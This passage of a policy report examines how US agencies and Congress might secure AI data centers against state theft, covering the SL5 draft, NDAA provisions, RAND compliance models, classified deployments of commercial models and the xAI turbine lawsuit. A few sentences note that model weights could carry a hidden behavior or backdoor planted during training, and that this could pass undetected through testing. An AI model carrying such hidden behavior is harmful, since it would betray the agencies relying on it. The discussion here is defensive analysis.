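*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes other ways to tie a model to its hardware. One uses tiny physical differences between chips as a fingerprint, so that the weights work correctly only on one particular chip. The most extreme builds the weights permanently into the silicon. A thief would then have no file to copy, and would have to steal the chips or take one apart. But every new model would need new chips, a serious drawback for an agency that wants to keep up with the leading models,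 which change within months.

### The 2028 or 2029 target

The hardware makes the Task Force's timetable look optimistic. Gekker and colleagues estimate that AI companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money. They estimate that SL5 would take at least five years with active support from national security agencies, or until 2031 at the earliest, counting from 2026.

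These are expert judgments and are not fully independent. Nevo is a senior author of the agenda, and three of its other authors are thanked in the SL5 draft. The agenda also discloses that Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI companies and governments, could profit from its recommendations. Still, people so close to the project would have little reason to exaggerate how long it will take.

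The Institute for Security and Technology expects that, on the present course, AI will probably begin to automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. The draft contains no cost estimate, so it is hard to judge how much money could speed up progress toward SL5.

An agency could adopt part of the design now. It could build the rooms, clear the staff, install two encryptors on each link and cap the outgoing data, because none of these needs a new kind of chip. But it would have to accept that anyone with physical access to an accelerator could attack it in ways its maker never tried to prevent.

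## How a technical standard could become binding

Neither SP 800-239 nor the SL5 draft is binding, but a finished standard could become binding in several ways. An agency can write it into its purchase contracts or make it a condition of classified work. An authorizing official can refuse to let a system operate unless it meets the standard, and Congress can impose the standard by law. Congress chose the contract route in December 2025, when it used its annual defense act to direct the Department of Defense to write security requirements for AI suppliers.

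### Routes from guidance to obligation

The Department of Defense buys under the government-wide Federal Acquisition Regulation and the department's own Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). Contracting officers put each DFARS clause into every contract of the type it covers, and a company accepts the clauses by signing the contract.

NIST guidance has become binding through contracts before. SP 800-171 explains how to protect controlled unclassified information, and a DFARS clause required defense contractors who handle such information to follow it. The Defense Department later created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check that they comply. CMMC requirements began to appear in contracts in November 2025, about ten years after NIST first published the guide, and a similar delay for AI data centers would span several generations of chips.

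A standard can become binding more quickly through system authorization than through contracts, because authorization needs no new contract rule. The Committee on National Security Systems could adopt an AI data center overlay for classified systems, and authorizing officials would then have to apply it. They could still tailor the controls and accept some risk, so the standard would apply less uniformly than under a contract clause.

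Congress has also told these officials to move faster by setting mandatory timelines for their work on cloud services in section 1521, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). An agreed standard would help them decide on time, whereas a deadline without one mostly leaves them less time to find problems.

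A company that wants classified work needs a facility clearance and must follow the government's operating manual for cleared contractors. The agency awarding a contract can add further security requirements to it. An agency could demand an SL5-style cap on outgoing data in its next contract, without waiting for NIST. But a company that served five agencies might face five different sets of requirements, some of them secret.

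A statute can apply to companies that sell nothing to the government, but it is the hardest of these instruments to revise. In *The NDAA* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold warn that technical thresholds written into law can quickly become outdated. Congress usually avoids this problem by ordering an agency to write the details, as it did in the 2026 act.

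### What Congress ordered in the fiscal 2026 act

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets defense policy and authorizes spending each year, although a separate appropriations act provides the money. Four sections of the fiscal 2026 act are most relevant to AI data centers. The last column gives the deadlines listed by the Congressional Research Service and by Basumallik and colleagues; the act may contain others.

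| Section | Duty | Listed deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | The Department of Defense must adopt a cybersecurity and governance policy for all AI systems it uses, covering counterfeit parts, poisoned data, jailbreaks and unauthorized access | None |
| 1513 | The department must develop physical and cyber security requirements for AI and apply them to contractors | Status update to Congress by 16 June 2026 |
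| 1531 | The department must ensure that plans for data centers on military bases consider energy and usage requirements | None |
| 6601 | The NSA must develop guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by states | None |

No policy, contract rule or guidance issued under these sections had appeared publicly by early December 2026, and neither had the June status update. This is weak evidence of inaction, because the update was to go to the congressional defense committees, not the public.

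Section 1512 concerns the department's own systems, so its policy would cover a data center the department ran for itself. That policy has to extend existing cybersecurity frameworks, so a completely separate rulebook for AI is unlikely. Section 1531 amends an earlier computing roadmap and has little to do with security, but it matters here mainly because a base needs enough power before it can host a large secure facility.

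Section 6601 addresses the threat described in the AI Action Plan most directly, since it names theft and sabotage by states. The NSA's AI Security Center is responsible for the work, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026). The center can draw on classified knowledge of how foreign intelligence services operate, which NIST's public drafts lack. But its product is guidance, which a company or agency could ignore unless a contract or an authorizing official required compliance.

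### How section 1513 could turn a NIST document into a contract term

Under section 1513, the department must work with industry and universities on a framework of security standards and best practices for AI. The framework must address risks including insider threats, poisoned data and tampering by adversaries. It must also be "risk-based", build on existing programs such as CMMC, and draw on NIST's SP 800 series.

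SP 800-239 belongs to that series, so this is its most direct path to becoming binding. But NIST released the draft about six weeks after the department's status update was due, so the department would have had to begin without it or wait.

The department must then amend DFARS "or take other similar action" so that the practices apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI. Hosting would cover a cloud company that runs a model for the department. Development might cover the site where a supplier trains its model, depending on how the department defines the systems the rule covers.

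Before imposing requirements, the department has to weigh their security benefits against how much they would slow AI down. This test gives the department wide discretion. It could justify strict rules for a facility that holds Top Secret data, or conclude that the same rules would delay useful models too much.

Observers disagree about which way it will lean. Basumallik and colleagues point to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy memo, which says that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is the greater risk. They think Congress may have to press the department to do the cost-benefit analysis properly. Kraus considers cybersecurity one of the few safety topics where Congress and the Pentagon seem to agree, since Hegseth's definition of responsible AI includes using it "securely".

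The Defense Department has good reason to want its own networks secure, but it may resist requirements that delay a supplier's newest model by six months. The SL5 draft would make this conflict severe because it calls for chips that nobody sells yet. A first DFARS rule is therefore more likely to require measures that suppliers can adopt now, such as background checks and firmware verification, than anything close to SL5.

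The act separately requires a department-wide method for assessing AI models, including their security, due in June 2027. The department then has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Basumallik and colleagues note that "major" means at least 500 users a year and excludes systems used only for research or testing. A model that served 200 analysts in one closely held compartment could therefore fall outside the mandatory assessments, even if its data were more sensitive than anything on a system with 50,000 users.

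### Houchin's proposal for a demonstration program

It is hard to write a standard for data centers that nobody has built yet. In June 2026 Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana proposed a program to test what works, in an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), the House version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA. The Department of Defense would "construct, prototype, and perform testing" on highly secure data centers. The under secretary for research and engineering would run the program, in consultation with the director of the NSA and the head of CAISI.

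The amendment set out five lines of work:

- prototype the technologies and controls needed to protect AI data centers from state attackers
- protect model weights and other sensitive assets from theft, sabotage and unauthorized access
- assess what such facilities need in physical security, cybersecurity, supply chains, defenses against insiders and incident response
- prototype secure inference-only clusters or devices that prevent anyone from extracting or changing the weights without permission, and that can prove, for example cryptographically, that only approved jobs are running
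- develop plans, budgets and cost estimates for building new facilities or converting old ones

Designers can block many of the operations a thief would use by restricting a cluster to running finished models. This work resembles both the pilot facilities in Nevo's essay and the secure weight module that Gekker and colleagues describe. The amendment didn't mention building a secure site for frontier training, but its wording didn't rule one out.

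The department would have had to brief the congressional defense committees within 180 days of enactment and report the results within a year. A year is enough time to test a rack of machines or run a test attack on an existing site, but hardly enough to design, build and accredit a new data center. The report was also to recommend further investments, so Houchin seems to have intended a first stage rather than a finished facility.

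The cost estimates might have been the most useful product, because the SL5 draft has none and Congress can't sensibly fund a building program without them. But the amendment authorized no specific sum and didn't require anyone to turn the findings into a standard.

### What the House adopted instead

The House appears to have adopted a much smaller version. Houchin's amendment 161, listed in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, directs the department to "assess existing AI data center security frameworks and tools" for the risk of espionage by states. The House approved it by voice vote in a package with dozens of other amendments.

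The one-line summary mentions no construction, prototypes or inference-only clusters, but it closely matches one stated purpose of the June text, which was to find out whether existing frameworks are good enough for classified AI work. Houchin most likely kept the study and dropped the building program, perhaps because a study is cheaper and easier to pass.

An assessment would still be useful if the department measured each framework against a defined attacker, which NIST didn't do in SP 800-239. But several groups have already compared the documents. Testing a real facility would add more than another comparison, because only a test can show whether the controls keep out a skilled team.

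The same package contained an amendment from Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas on voluntary guidance for the department's AI contractors, covering insider threats, espionage and other risks from personnel. Section 1513 already requires the department to address insider threats in standards that will bind contractors, so the voluntary guidance might serve as a stopgap or give the department a reason to postpone those standards.

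### Where the fiscal 2027 bill stands

On 30 June, the House rejected the terms for debating the bill by 198 to 224 (House Rules Committee Democrats, *H.R. 8800*, 2026). According to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026), a watchdog group, the House then passed the bill 216 to 212 on 22 July. A motion to take up the Senate version failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed to cut off debate.

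POGO expected negotiators to merge the House bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version, whether or not the full Senate debated that version. Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the two texts in mid-October in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. No agreed version had appeared by early December, so Houchin's amendment was not yet law and the negotiators could still drop it.

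Neither chamber's bill is known to contain a complete standard for secure AI data centers, but both have related provisions. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee text from May, includes a roadmap for modernizing networks that carry Top Secret and special access data, along with their AI computing infrastructure. Special access programs add restrictions beyond the classification level. Officials could use the roadmap to decide where to put high-security data centers and how to connect users to them.

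The same House text would create a framework for deploying new AI models quickly, with security and authorization as part of the process, and a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Incident reports would help the people who maintain a standard see which controls fail in practice. The deployment framework is section 1512 of the House text, which can be confused with section 1512 of the 2026 act, the cybersecurity policy.

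A summary from the Senate Armed Services Committee describes a strategy and roadmap for private data centers on military bases. Base fences and guards would help protect these sites, but being on a base does not automatically make a private facility fit for classified data. The House defense spending bill would also require scrutiny of proposed data centers on bases, according to *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, June 2026).

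The Senate committee also wants security standards for AI agents and a study of commercial online software on classified networks. Another provision would standardize how the military services grant authorizations to operate, with machine-readable data and real-time monitoring. This could do more for a future data center standard than the provisions that mention AI, because one overlay could work for every service if they all checked controls the same way.

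Intelligence agencies have a separate authorization bill. The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the intelligence committee reported in May, has a title on AI. Section 703 covers AI policies, standards and guidance for the intelligence agencies, and section 704 would give the NSA's AI Security Center additional functions and requirements. None of the title's 11 section headings mentions data centers.

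### RAND's models of compliance

A standard needs more than legal authority to work. For the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), Mitch, Malone and colleagues interviewed experts and studied seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that a regime needs a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties or other means of enforcement. If one of these is weak, more organizations fail to comply.

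Requirements for high-security AI data centers are only beginning to take shape. The AI Action Plan named four lead agencies but put none of them in charge, and the drafts don't assign any agency to inspect sites or penalize noncompliance.

RAND designed its models for AI developers in general, but the table applies them to a high-security data center that a company owns or operates. The inspection and enforcement columns follow RAND, while the payment column is inferred from how similar programs work.

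| Model | Who inspects | Who would probably pay | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | A new institute in the Commerce Department, through audits, visits and test attacks | Taxpayers for the inspectors, the company for its defenses | Corrective plan, rising penalties, suspension of operations, public disclosure |
| Authorization for federal use | An outside assessor, under an AI extension of FedRAMP | The company, which would recover the cost in its prices | Corrective plan, then suspension or loss of authorization |
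| Industry certification | An outside auditor, with review by an industry committee | Member companies | Corrective plan, suspension or loss of the certificate, public disclosure |
| Self-regulation with government help | No required inspector | The company, with some government testing and vetting | No formal penalty |

Government enforcement is the only model that Mitch and colleagues credit with defending against state attackers. It would require a new law and burden companies the most. For a classified site, the NSA or a defense agency would be a more suitable inspector than the Commerce Department, whose staff would need clearances and detailed knowledge of secret systems. Classified sites would also have to forgo public disclosure, because a foreign intelligence service could use a published list of failures to decide where to attack. A classified report to Congress could put pressure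 on the operator without that risk.

Regulators can credibly threaten to suspend operations at a private training site, but the threat is less credible against a data center that military commanders depend on, because switching it off might do more harm than the security flaw. Regulators would need milder measures there, such as removing the most sensitive data until the operator fixes the problem.

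Authorization for federal use most closely resembles the existing process for cloud services. The company hires an assessor and submits a security plan, and the government decides whether to grant authorization. RAND's version relies on regular vulnerability scans and periodic audits. Scans mostly find known flaws, but the most capable attacker RAND considers has a stock of unknown ones. An agency that adopted this model would therefore have to add its own test attacks, which RAND requires only under government enforcement.

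An industry certificate could spread good practice quickly, and the companies involved in the SL5 project might be able to agree on its contents. But companies that write their own rules have a reason to keep compliance affordable. An agency could accept the certificate as evidence about a supplier without treating it as permission to handle secret data.

Under self-regulation, each company would largely decide for itself how to defend against state attackers. The useful part of this approach is access to government penetration tests and personnel vetting, which companies can't easily buy. Those services would also strengthen any of the other approaches.

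If the government owns the data center, most of the table does not apply. Taxpayers fund everything, so fining an agency only moves public money around. The official who authorizes the system works for the agency that wants it running. The best remedy is an inspector from outside the agency, such as the NSA, with the power to report failures directly to officials above the agency.

### Companies that don't sell to the government

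The main objection to contract rules is that they bind only companies that want government business. RAND makes this point about authorization for federal use and adds that very strict requirements could drive developers away. A company might then keep its best model out of government. Or it might sell the government an older model from a separate, well-protected site and leave its newest weights in an ordinary data center, where they would be easier to steal.

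Much of this objection does not apply to the facilities in the AI Action Plan. Anyone who runs a model on the government's secret data works for the government or is part of it, so the government can make the standard binding on them through a contract or an authorization. The government can also pay more for better security, and nobody has to regulate the rest of the industry first.

The objection remains strong if the aim is to protect frontier models wherever they are. Section 1513 might extend to a supplier's development site, but the supplier could refuse the terms. Contract disputes with leading developers do happen, such as the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic in February 2026 that Basumallik and colleagues mention. A buyer that wants the newest models from several companies is also less able to insist on rules that some of them reject.

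Only a statute could cover a company that doesn't sell to the government. A bipartisan draft bill from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would partly do this. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, whether or not they sell to the government. They would have to publish risk assessments and hire an auditor licensed under a program run by CAISI.

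Those audits would check compliance with the draft's transparency requirements, not whether a building could withstand an attack by a foreign intelligence service. Section 321 of the text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) calls for a report on the security of model weights, data centers and open-source software.

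## How defense and intelligence agencies run commercial models on classified systems

Agencies have acted on the AI Action Plan's second recommendation, to use classified computing more widely, without waiting for a new security standard. Anthropic says it was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, where agencies use them for tasks such as intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Until February 2026, its model Claude was the only one available on the systems that handle the military's most sensitive work, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026).

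The Department of Defense has since made agreements with eight companies to provide AI for "lawful operational use" on IL6 and IL7 networks. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists them as SpaceX (now the owner of Elon Musk's AI company xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. IL6 is for Secret data. The announcement doesn't define IL7, which presumably covers Top Secret.

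### The route onto a classified network

Agencies publish little about how they bring a commercial model onto a classified system, but company statements, court filings and the general rules for such systems show the main steps.

The agency first needs a contract that sets out what it may do with the model, and an authorization to operate for the system that will run it. Using a cloud provider can save time, because the model can run on machines that an official has already authorized. *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS* describes one such case, in which the software company Palantir offered Claude on Amazon's cloud at IL6. The agency can also test the model before using it. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic told a federal appeals court the Pentagon can do this.

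The developer may then adapt the model. Anthropic fine-tuned a version of Claude Sonnet for the classified environment, according to a sworn declaration summarized in *Anthropic vs DoW 6*, a commentary on the company's legal dispute with the Pentagon. One likely reason is that a public model may refuse to discuss a document marked Secret. Refusing makes sense when the user is a member of the public, but cleared analysts need a model that will work with such documents. The developer can adapt the model on its own premises as long as it uses no classified data.

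Next, the weights have to cross the air gap. Staff typically copy them to an encrypted drive and carry it in, or send them through a device that passes data in only one direction. On arrival, they check the files' digital fingerprint against the developer's and scan for malicious code. The fingerprint would still match if someone had tampered with the model during training. Unclassified files can move onto a classified network fairly easily, but anything leaving it needs a review.

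The model then runs on machines inside the closed network, which must also contain everything the developer's public service normally provides, including software libraries, document search and the filters that screen requests. According to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI limits its classified deployment to cloud data centers and excludes "edge devices", such as a computer aboard a drone. OpenAI did this to keep its models out of autonomous weapons, but the limit also protects the weights, since an enemy could capture a device in the field.

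Each update requires repeating most of these steps, so the classified copy of a model can fall behind the public one. President Trump gave agencies 120 days in his June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, to revise their purchasing so they could quickly bring in the newest models from several companies. He also ordered joint exchanges of data and models that users on several closed networks can reach. One inspected copy of a model could then serve many agencies, but tampering with that copy would affect all of them.

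Replacing one company's model with another's can take months. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in February 2026 over the company's limits on military use. By June, its move to other suppliers was about two-thirds complete and causing minimal disruption, according to comments by the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, reported in MeriTalk.

Logs of requests and answers normally stay on the classified network, so the agency does most of the searching for signs of misuse or attempts to copy the model. On a public service, the developer's staff can do this, and they may know much more than the agency about how the model tends to fail.

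### What the developer can still see and change

The best public evidence on this point comes from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. After the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk, government lawyers argued in March that the company's access to the department's "technical and operational warfighting infrastructure" posed an unacceptable risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. Anthropic replied in April that it cannot control a model, shut it down or see how people use it once the Pentagon has deployed it.

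The government later backed away from its claim. In the *Anthropic v. DoW summary judgment order* (2026), the judge wrote that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access". This is stronger evidence than the company's own statement because the government had a strong reason to contest it. The judge added that, as the government conceded, Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The weights could still contain a flaw or a hidden behavior, which would need no connection to the developer.

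OpenAI describes a different arrangement, in which it keeps full control over the safeguards around its models. It runs and can update classifiers, which are programs that check whether a use breaks the agreed limits. Its engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and its safety researchers are also involved. The contract allows use for all lawful purposes but rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control.

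The Department of Defense also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The February contract therefore excluded some of the agencies most likely to process raw intelligence. It is unclear whether the later agreements with eight companies changed this.

OpenAI's control over its safeguards may also conflict with NSPM-11. Agencies must now ensure, through contract terms or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. An updated classifier could block a request that worked the day before. OpenAI could probably keep its classifiers if the agency approved each update first, but it would no longer have full discretion over them.

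Keeping the developer out of the classified system prevents an attacker who breaks into the company from sending malicious code through its update channel. It also prevents the developer from quickly fixing weaknesses found in the model. Cleared company staff on site can help with fixes, but they are additional insiders whom the agency has to vet and supervise.

### Where the models run

Venado, a government supercomputer in New Mexico, is one of the best-documented examples. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August 2025 that Venado, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year, was running OpenAI's o3 model. Researchers at the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia nuclear weapons laboratories share the machine and may use it for national security research, including studies of how plutonium ages and of safeguards against biological threats. OpenAI had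 said in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to install the model.

Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper superchips, which each combine an ordinary processor with an accelerator. At about one kilowatt each, they would draw roughly 2.6 megawatts, far below the 100-megawatt threshold in the White House's order on data center permits. A classified site can therefore provide a strong model to many researchers without being a giant AI data center. The laboratory didn't state the machine's classification level or name a security standard in its announcement.

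Amazon owns and runs its classified cloud. It opened an air-gapped region for Top Secret data in 2014 and one for Secret data in 2017, according to Amazon's account of its government business. In June 2026 it introduced AWS Secret Cloud for Industry, which lets defense contractors run their classified work on the infrastructure the Department of Defense already uses. Contractors previously had to build and maintain separate systems on their own premises.

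Each contractor gets a physically and logically isolated environment, and Amazon suggests using it to run models on classified data or train them on sensitive operational information. The defense company Northrop Grumman is the first customer. Amazon hasn't disclosed where the machines are or how many accelerators they contain. AWS's *Secret Cloud* lists authorizations under IL6 and ICD 503, the intelligence community's directive on system risk, and the new service presumably relies on these. Moving many contractors to one experienced provider may well improve their security on average, but it also gives attackers a reason to target that provider.

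Amazon is also offering intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits through October 2030 for moving work from their own computers to its cloud. The nuclear weapons agency that oversees the three laboratories has authorized an Amazon-based cloud for Secret information about nuclear weapons.

A service from CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, and the defense contractor Leidos would come closer to the facility the AI Action Plan describes. CoreWeave (2026) announced on 30 July that it planned to offer its training and inference platform inside data centers accredited as SCIFs. Leidos would help with accreditation, run cyber operations and connect the service to defense and intelligence programs. The service would use machines designed for AI from the start and serve agencies that handle the most sensitive data.

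So far, this is a plan, and the companies give no site, size or opening date. The amount of computing will depend on what agencies need and what Congress funds. The companies intend to use the same technology as the most advanced commercial AI systems. That should give agencies current performance, but it also brings in the weaknesses of commercial chips and firmware. The companies also want to link the service to military units in the field, and each link would add another route for data to leave the data center.

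The Army's plans are less specific. *The Army wants to build a better data center* (Myers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Army was moving ahead with data centers and manufacturing upgrades after a call for ideas drew 200 proposals from industry. It is unclear whether any of these data centers would hold classified data or run large AI models. They could instead handle payroll or maintenance records, which need much less protection.

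| System | Owner of the machines | Status | Data level | Published size | Known security standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venado | US government | Running o3 in August 2025 | Classified, level not given | 2,560 superchips | None named |
| AWS Secret Cloud for Industry | Amazon | First customer named in June 2026 | Secret | None | Probably IL6 and ICD 503, as for AWS's Secret cloud |
| CoreWeave and Leidos service | Probably CoreWeave | Planned | Probably up to compartmented intelligence | None | SCIF accreditation planned |
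| Army data centers | Unclear | Planned | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### Accredited for secrets or built to SL5

In their announcements about Venado, Amazon's cloud and the CoreWeave service, the laboratory and the companies make security claims about authorization, isolation and the handling of classified data. They do not claim that the facilities could withstand a top-priority operation by a leading state. Accreditation means that an official has accepted the remaining risk. It does not mean that the site could defeat most such operations, which SL5 would require.

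Both approaches use measures such as guarded rooms, cleared staff and closed networks. But a site can have all of these and still let one administrator copy the weights, let data leave fast enough for a whole model to get out overnight, or use accelerators that weren't designed to resist someone with physical access. The SL5 draft has rules against each of these weaknesses.

Venado and Amazon's first classified regions were in use before the SL5 draft appeared in March 2026, so their designers could not have followed it. The operators may have strong defenses that they keep secret for good reason, so an agency's overseers can't tell from the public record whether these sites would withstand a top state attacker.

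Existing sites might be able to add one SL5 measure, a cap on outgoing data. Public figures on military use suggest that this would be practical. Users of Maven, the military's targeting and intelligence software, process nearly two billion tokens a day on the department's Top Secret network, according to a court filing quoted in *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026). At four bytes per token, that averages about 740 kilobits per second.

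Even if all those tokens had to leave an enclave, the average traffic would fit within a limit of one megabit per second, at which stealing a frontier model would take months. The outbound capacity needed is probably much smaller, because the total presumably includes the documents users send to the model as well as its answers. Busy hours, images and AI agents would require more capacity, but the connection could still be capped.

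### The Mississippi lawsuit

The figures on Maven became public because of a lawsuit about air pollution. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI for running gas turbines without air permits in Southaven, Mississippi. The turbines power xAI data centers in neighboring Tennessee. By June there were 57 of them, according to the plaintiffs' filings cited in Mississippi Free Press' *Trump administration backs xAI in Southaven air pollution lawsuit* (2026). The NAACP wants the court to stop the turbines until xAI gets permits and to impose penalties of $124,426 per day of violation. Mississippi's environmental regulator had decided that xAI didn't need the permits.

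On 15 June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) argues that cutting off the power would threaten national security because the military relies on xAI's model, Grok. The department attached a declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who called Grok's continued availability "a matter of paramount national security". Stanley wrote that Grok, used through Maven, had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the war with Iran.

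The Justice Department's brief does not describe the data centers near Memphis as classified facilities. The copy of Grok on the Top Secret network presumably runs on authorized machines, which may be somewhere else. If they are, shutting down the turbines would not switch off that copy.

Stanley's more convincing argument was that without the power plant, according to Terrill's account of his remarks, xAI would lose capacity to train and improve Grok, including the government version. He also mentioned the risk of having too little computing in reserve. On this account, the military depends on the commercial site much as it depends on an aircraft factory. If the factory closes, the military can keep using the aircraft it has, but it gets no replacements or improvements.

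There are good reasons to doubt that the dependence is as great as the government claims. By Stanley's own count, Grok is one of three models suited to critical work on Secret and Top Secret networks, so the other two could take over some of its tasks. The NAACP has asked for a shutdown only until xAI complies with the law. xAI might also find other electricity or rent computing elsewhere, though either could cause delays. Laura Thoms of Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, called the government's intervention an attempt to shield wealthy technology companies from pollution laws.

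No court has decided whether the national security claim is true. The Justice Department argued that the judge could not review its reasons for ending the case. On 19 October the court let the government join the suit but refused to dismiss it (Earthjustice, *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court*, 2026). The Justice Department also filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it can end the suit (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

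On 30 October, Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her conclusions that the NAACP has the right to sue and that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's rules. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

If the government is right that the military depends on xAI, xAI's data centers are a security problem as well as an energy problem. A foreign state could steal Grok's weights there, plant a hidden behavior in the next version, or sabotage the turbines, all without entering a classified facility. If the Pentagon's tests missed the hidden behavior, staff would later carry it across the air gap with the model.

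By publicly calling Grok vital to military operations, the government may also have given a hostile state a reason to make xAI a top-priority target.

SCIF and IL6 rules don't apply to a commercial site just because the military uses what it produces. The Pentagon could set security terms in its contract with the company, and the regulations that Congress ordered in section 1513 may eventually cover places where contractors develop AI. In the lawsuit, the government bases its case on keeping the electricity on, not on how well the site is protected.

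A commercial site whose loss the Pentagon considers a threat to national security would need strong protection for the model weights, checks against tampering during training, and a power supply that one attack or court order couldn't cut off. The Pentagon could reasonably require these protections without applying every rule for a classified facility. If the site holds no secret government data, most of its staff may not need clearances and most of its rooms may not need to be SCIFs.

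## What frontier training needs that model use does not

Companies now train frontier models on unclassified machines, and agencies run finished copies on closed networks. Moving training into a high-security AI data center would require a far larger facility and would conflict with several rules in the SL5 draft. Some of these conflicts can be resolved with money and time, but others may be barriers because nobody yet knows how to do the work under those rules.

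### Four kinds of work

The table gives rough orders of magnitude, and the estimates that follow explain the main ones.

| | Pretraining | Large-scale reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on classified data | Inference on a classified network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and power | Up to hundreds of thousands of chips and a gigawatt or more | Similar at the largest developers | Hundreds to thousands of chips, up to a few megawatts | Hundreds to thousands of chips, up to a few megawatts |
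| Links between sites | Constant heavy traffic if several sites take part | Regular deliveries of new weights | None | None, apart from a backup site |
| Outside data | Trillions of words, mostly from the web | Tasks, software and web pages | The agency's own files | Users' questions and documents |
| Code changes | Daily experiments, fewer changes to the main run | Daily, plus code the model writes | Between runs | With each new model or repair |
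| People with access | Hundreds to thousands | The same, plus the authors of the tasks | Dozens | Dozens of operators; users never handle the weights |

Training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, by a common rule of thumb. Inference takes about two, because it doesn't compute changes to the weights. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and uses all of them for every token. Pretraining it on 50 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹² × 5 × 10¹³, or 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Fine-tuning it on 10 million classified reports of 1,000 tokens each takes 6 × 10²² operations, which is 5,000 times fewer.

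Current military use is also modest by this measure. Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens a day on the Top Secret network, which would take about 4 × 10²¹ operations with the example model. If each chip averages 100 trillion operations per second, about 460 chips could do the work on roughly half a megawatt. Busy hours would require more chips, and AI agents could raise the total many times over. Many frontier models use only some of their weights for each token, which would reduce the computation and therefore the chips and power needed.

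Reinforcement learning is harder to estimate because developers rarely publish how much they do. In July 2025 xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining, on a cluster of 200,000 chips. Much of the computing goes into running the model to produce attempts at each task, so reinforcement learning resembles inference more than pretraining does. But the weights keep changing, so the machines that produce the attempts need updated copies.

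### A campus and a machine room

In March 2025, the developer Crusoe announced a design for a campus in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses. The design included eight buildings, about 4 million square feet of floor space and 1.2 gigawatts of power, with up to 50,000 accelerators per building. Companies have since announced larger sites. Venado, the classified supercomputer at Los Alamos that runs OpenAI's o3, is a convenient comparison, although it also runs scientific simulations.

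| | Abilene campus, as planned in 2025 | Venado |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Up to 400,000 | 2,560 |
| Power | 1,200 megawatts | About 2.6 megawatts |
| Floor area | About 4 million square feet | About 8,700 square feet (estimate) |
| Time to pretrain the example model | About three weeks | About nine years |
| Time to fine-tune it on 10 million reports | Minutes | About 16 hours |
| People to clear | About 2,500 (estimate) | About 30 (estimate) |

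The training times are based on an assumed 400 trillion operations per second per chip, which is reasonable for Venado but low for the newer chips in Abilene. Venado's floor area is estimated by assuming the same space per megawatt as the campus, and comes to a little less than two basketball courts.

The staff figures depend on more assumptions. The SL5 draft requires two authorized people in a secure area at all times. Covering one post around the clock takes about five employees, so each area needs ten. With another 20 engineers and administrators, a site like Venado would need 30 people. On the campus, eight secure areas would need 80 people just to meet this rule. If each building had 50 technicians, and 2,000 of the developer's researchers and engineers worked on the training network, the total would be 2,480. Neither figure includes the agency's analysts, since they already have clearances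 and don't handle the weights.

Large training runs also need frequent repairs. Meta reported that a 54-day run for its Llama 3 model, on 16,384 chips, had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 400,000 chips would have one every eight minutes, and a run on Venado's chips would have one about every 20 hours. If a technician had to touch the equipment in only a tenth of the interruptions to the 400,000-chip run, that would mean about 19 visits a day to machines that hold the weights. In an inference service, a failure usually stops one copy of the model while the others keep answering, so the repair can wait for a cleared technician.

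Vetting 2,500 people mainly takes money and time, but some researchers cannot get a clearance at all, including many who are not US citizens. A developer could give only cleared staff access to its newest model, though this would exclude some of the people best able to improve it.

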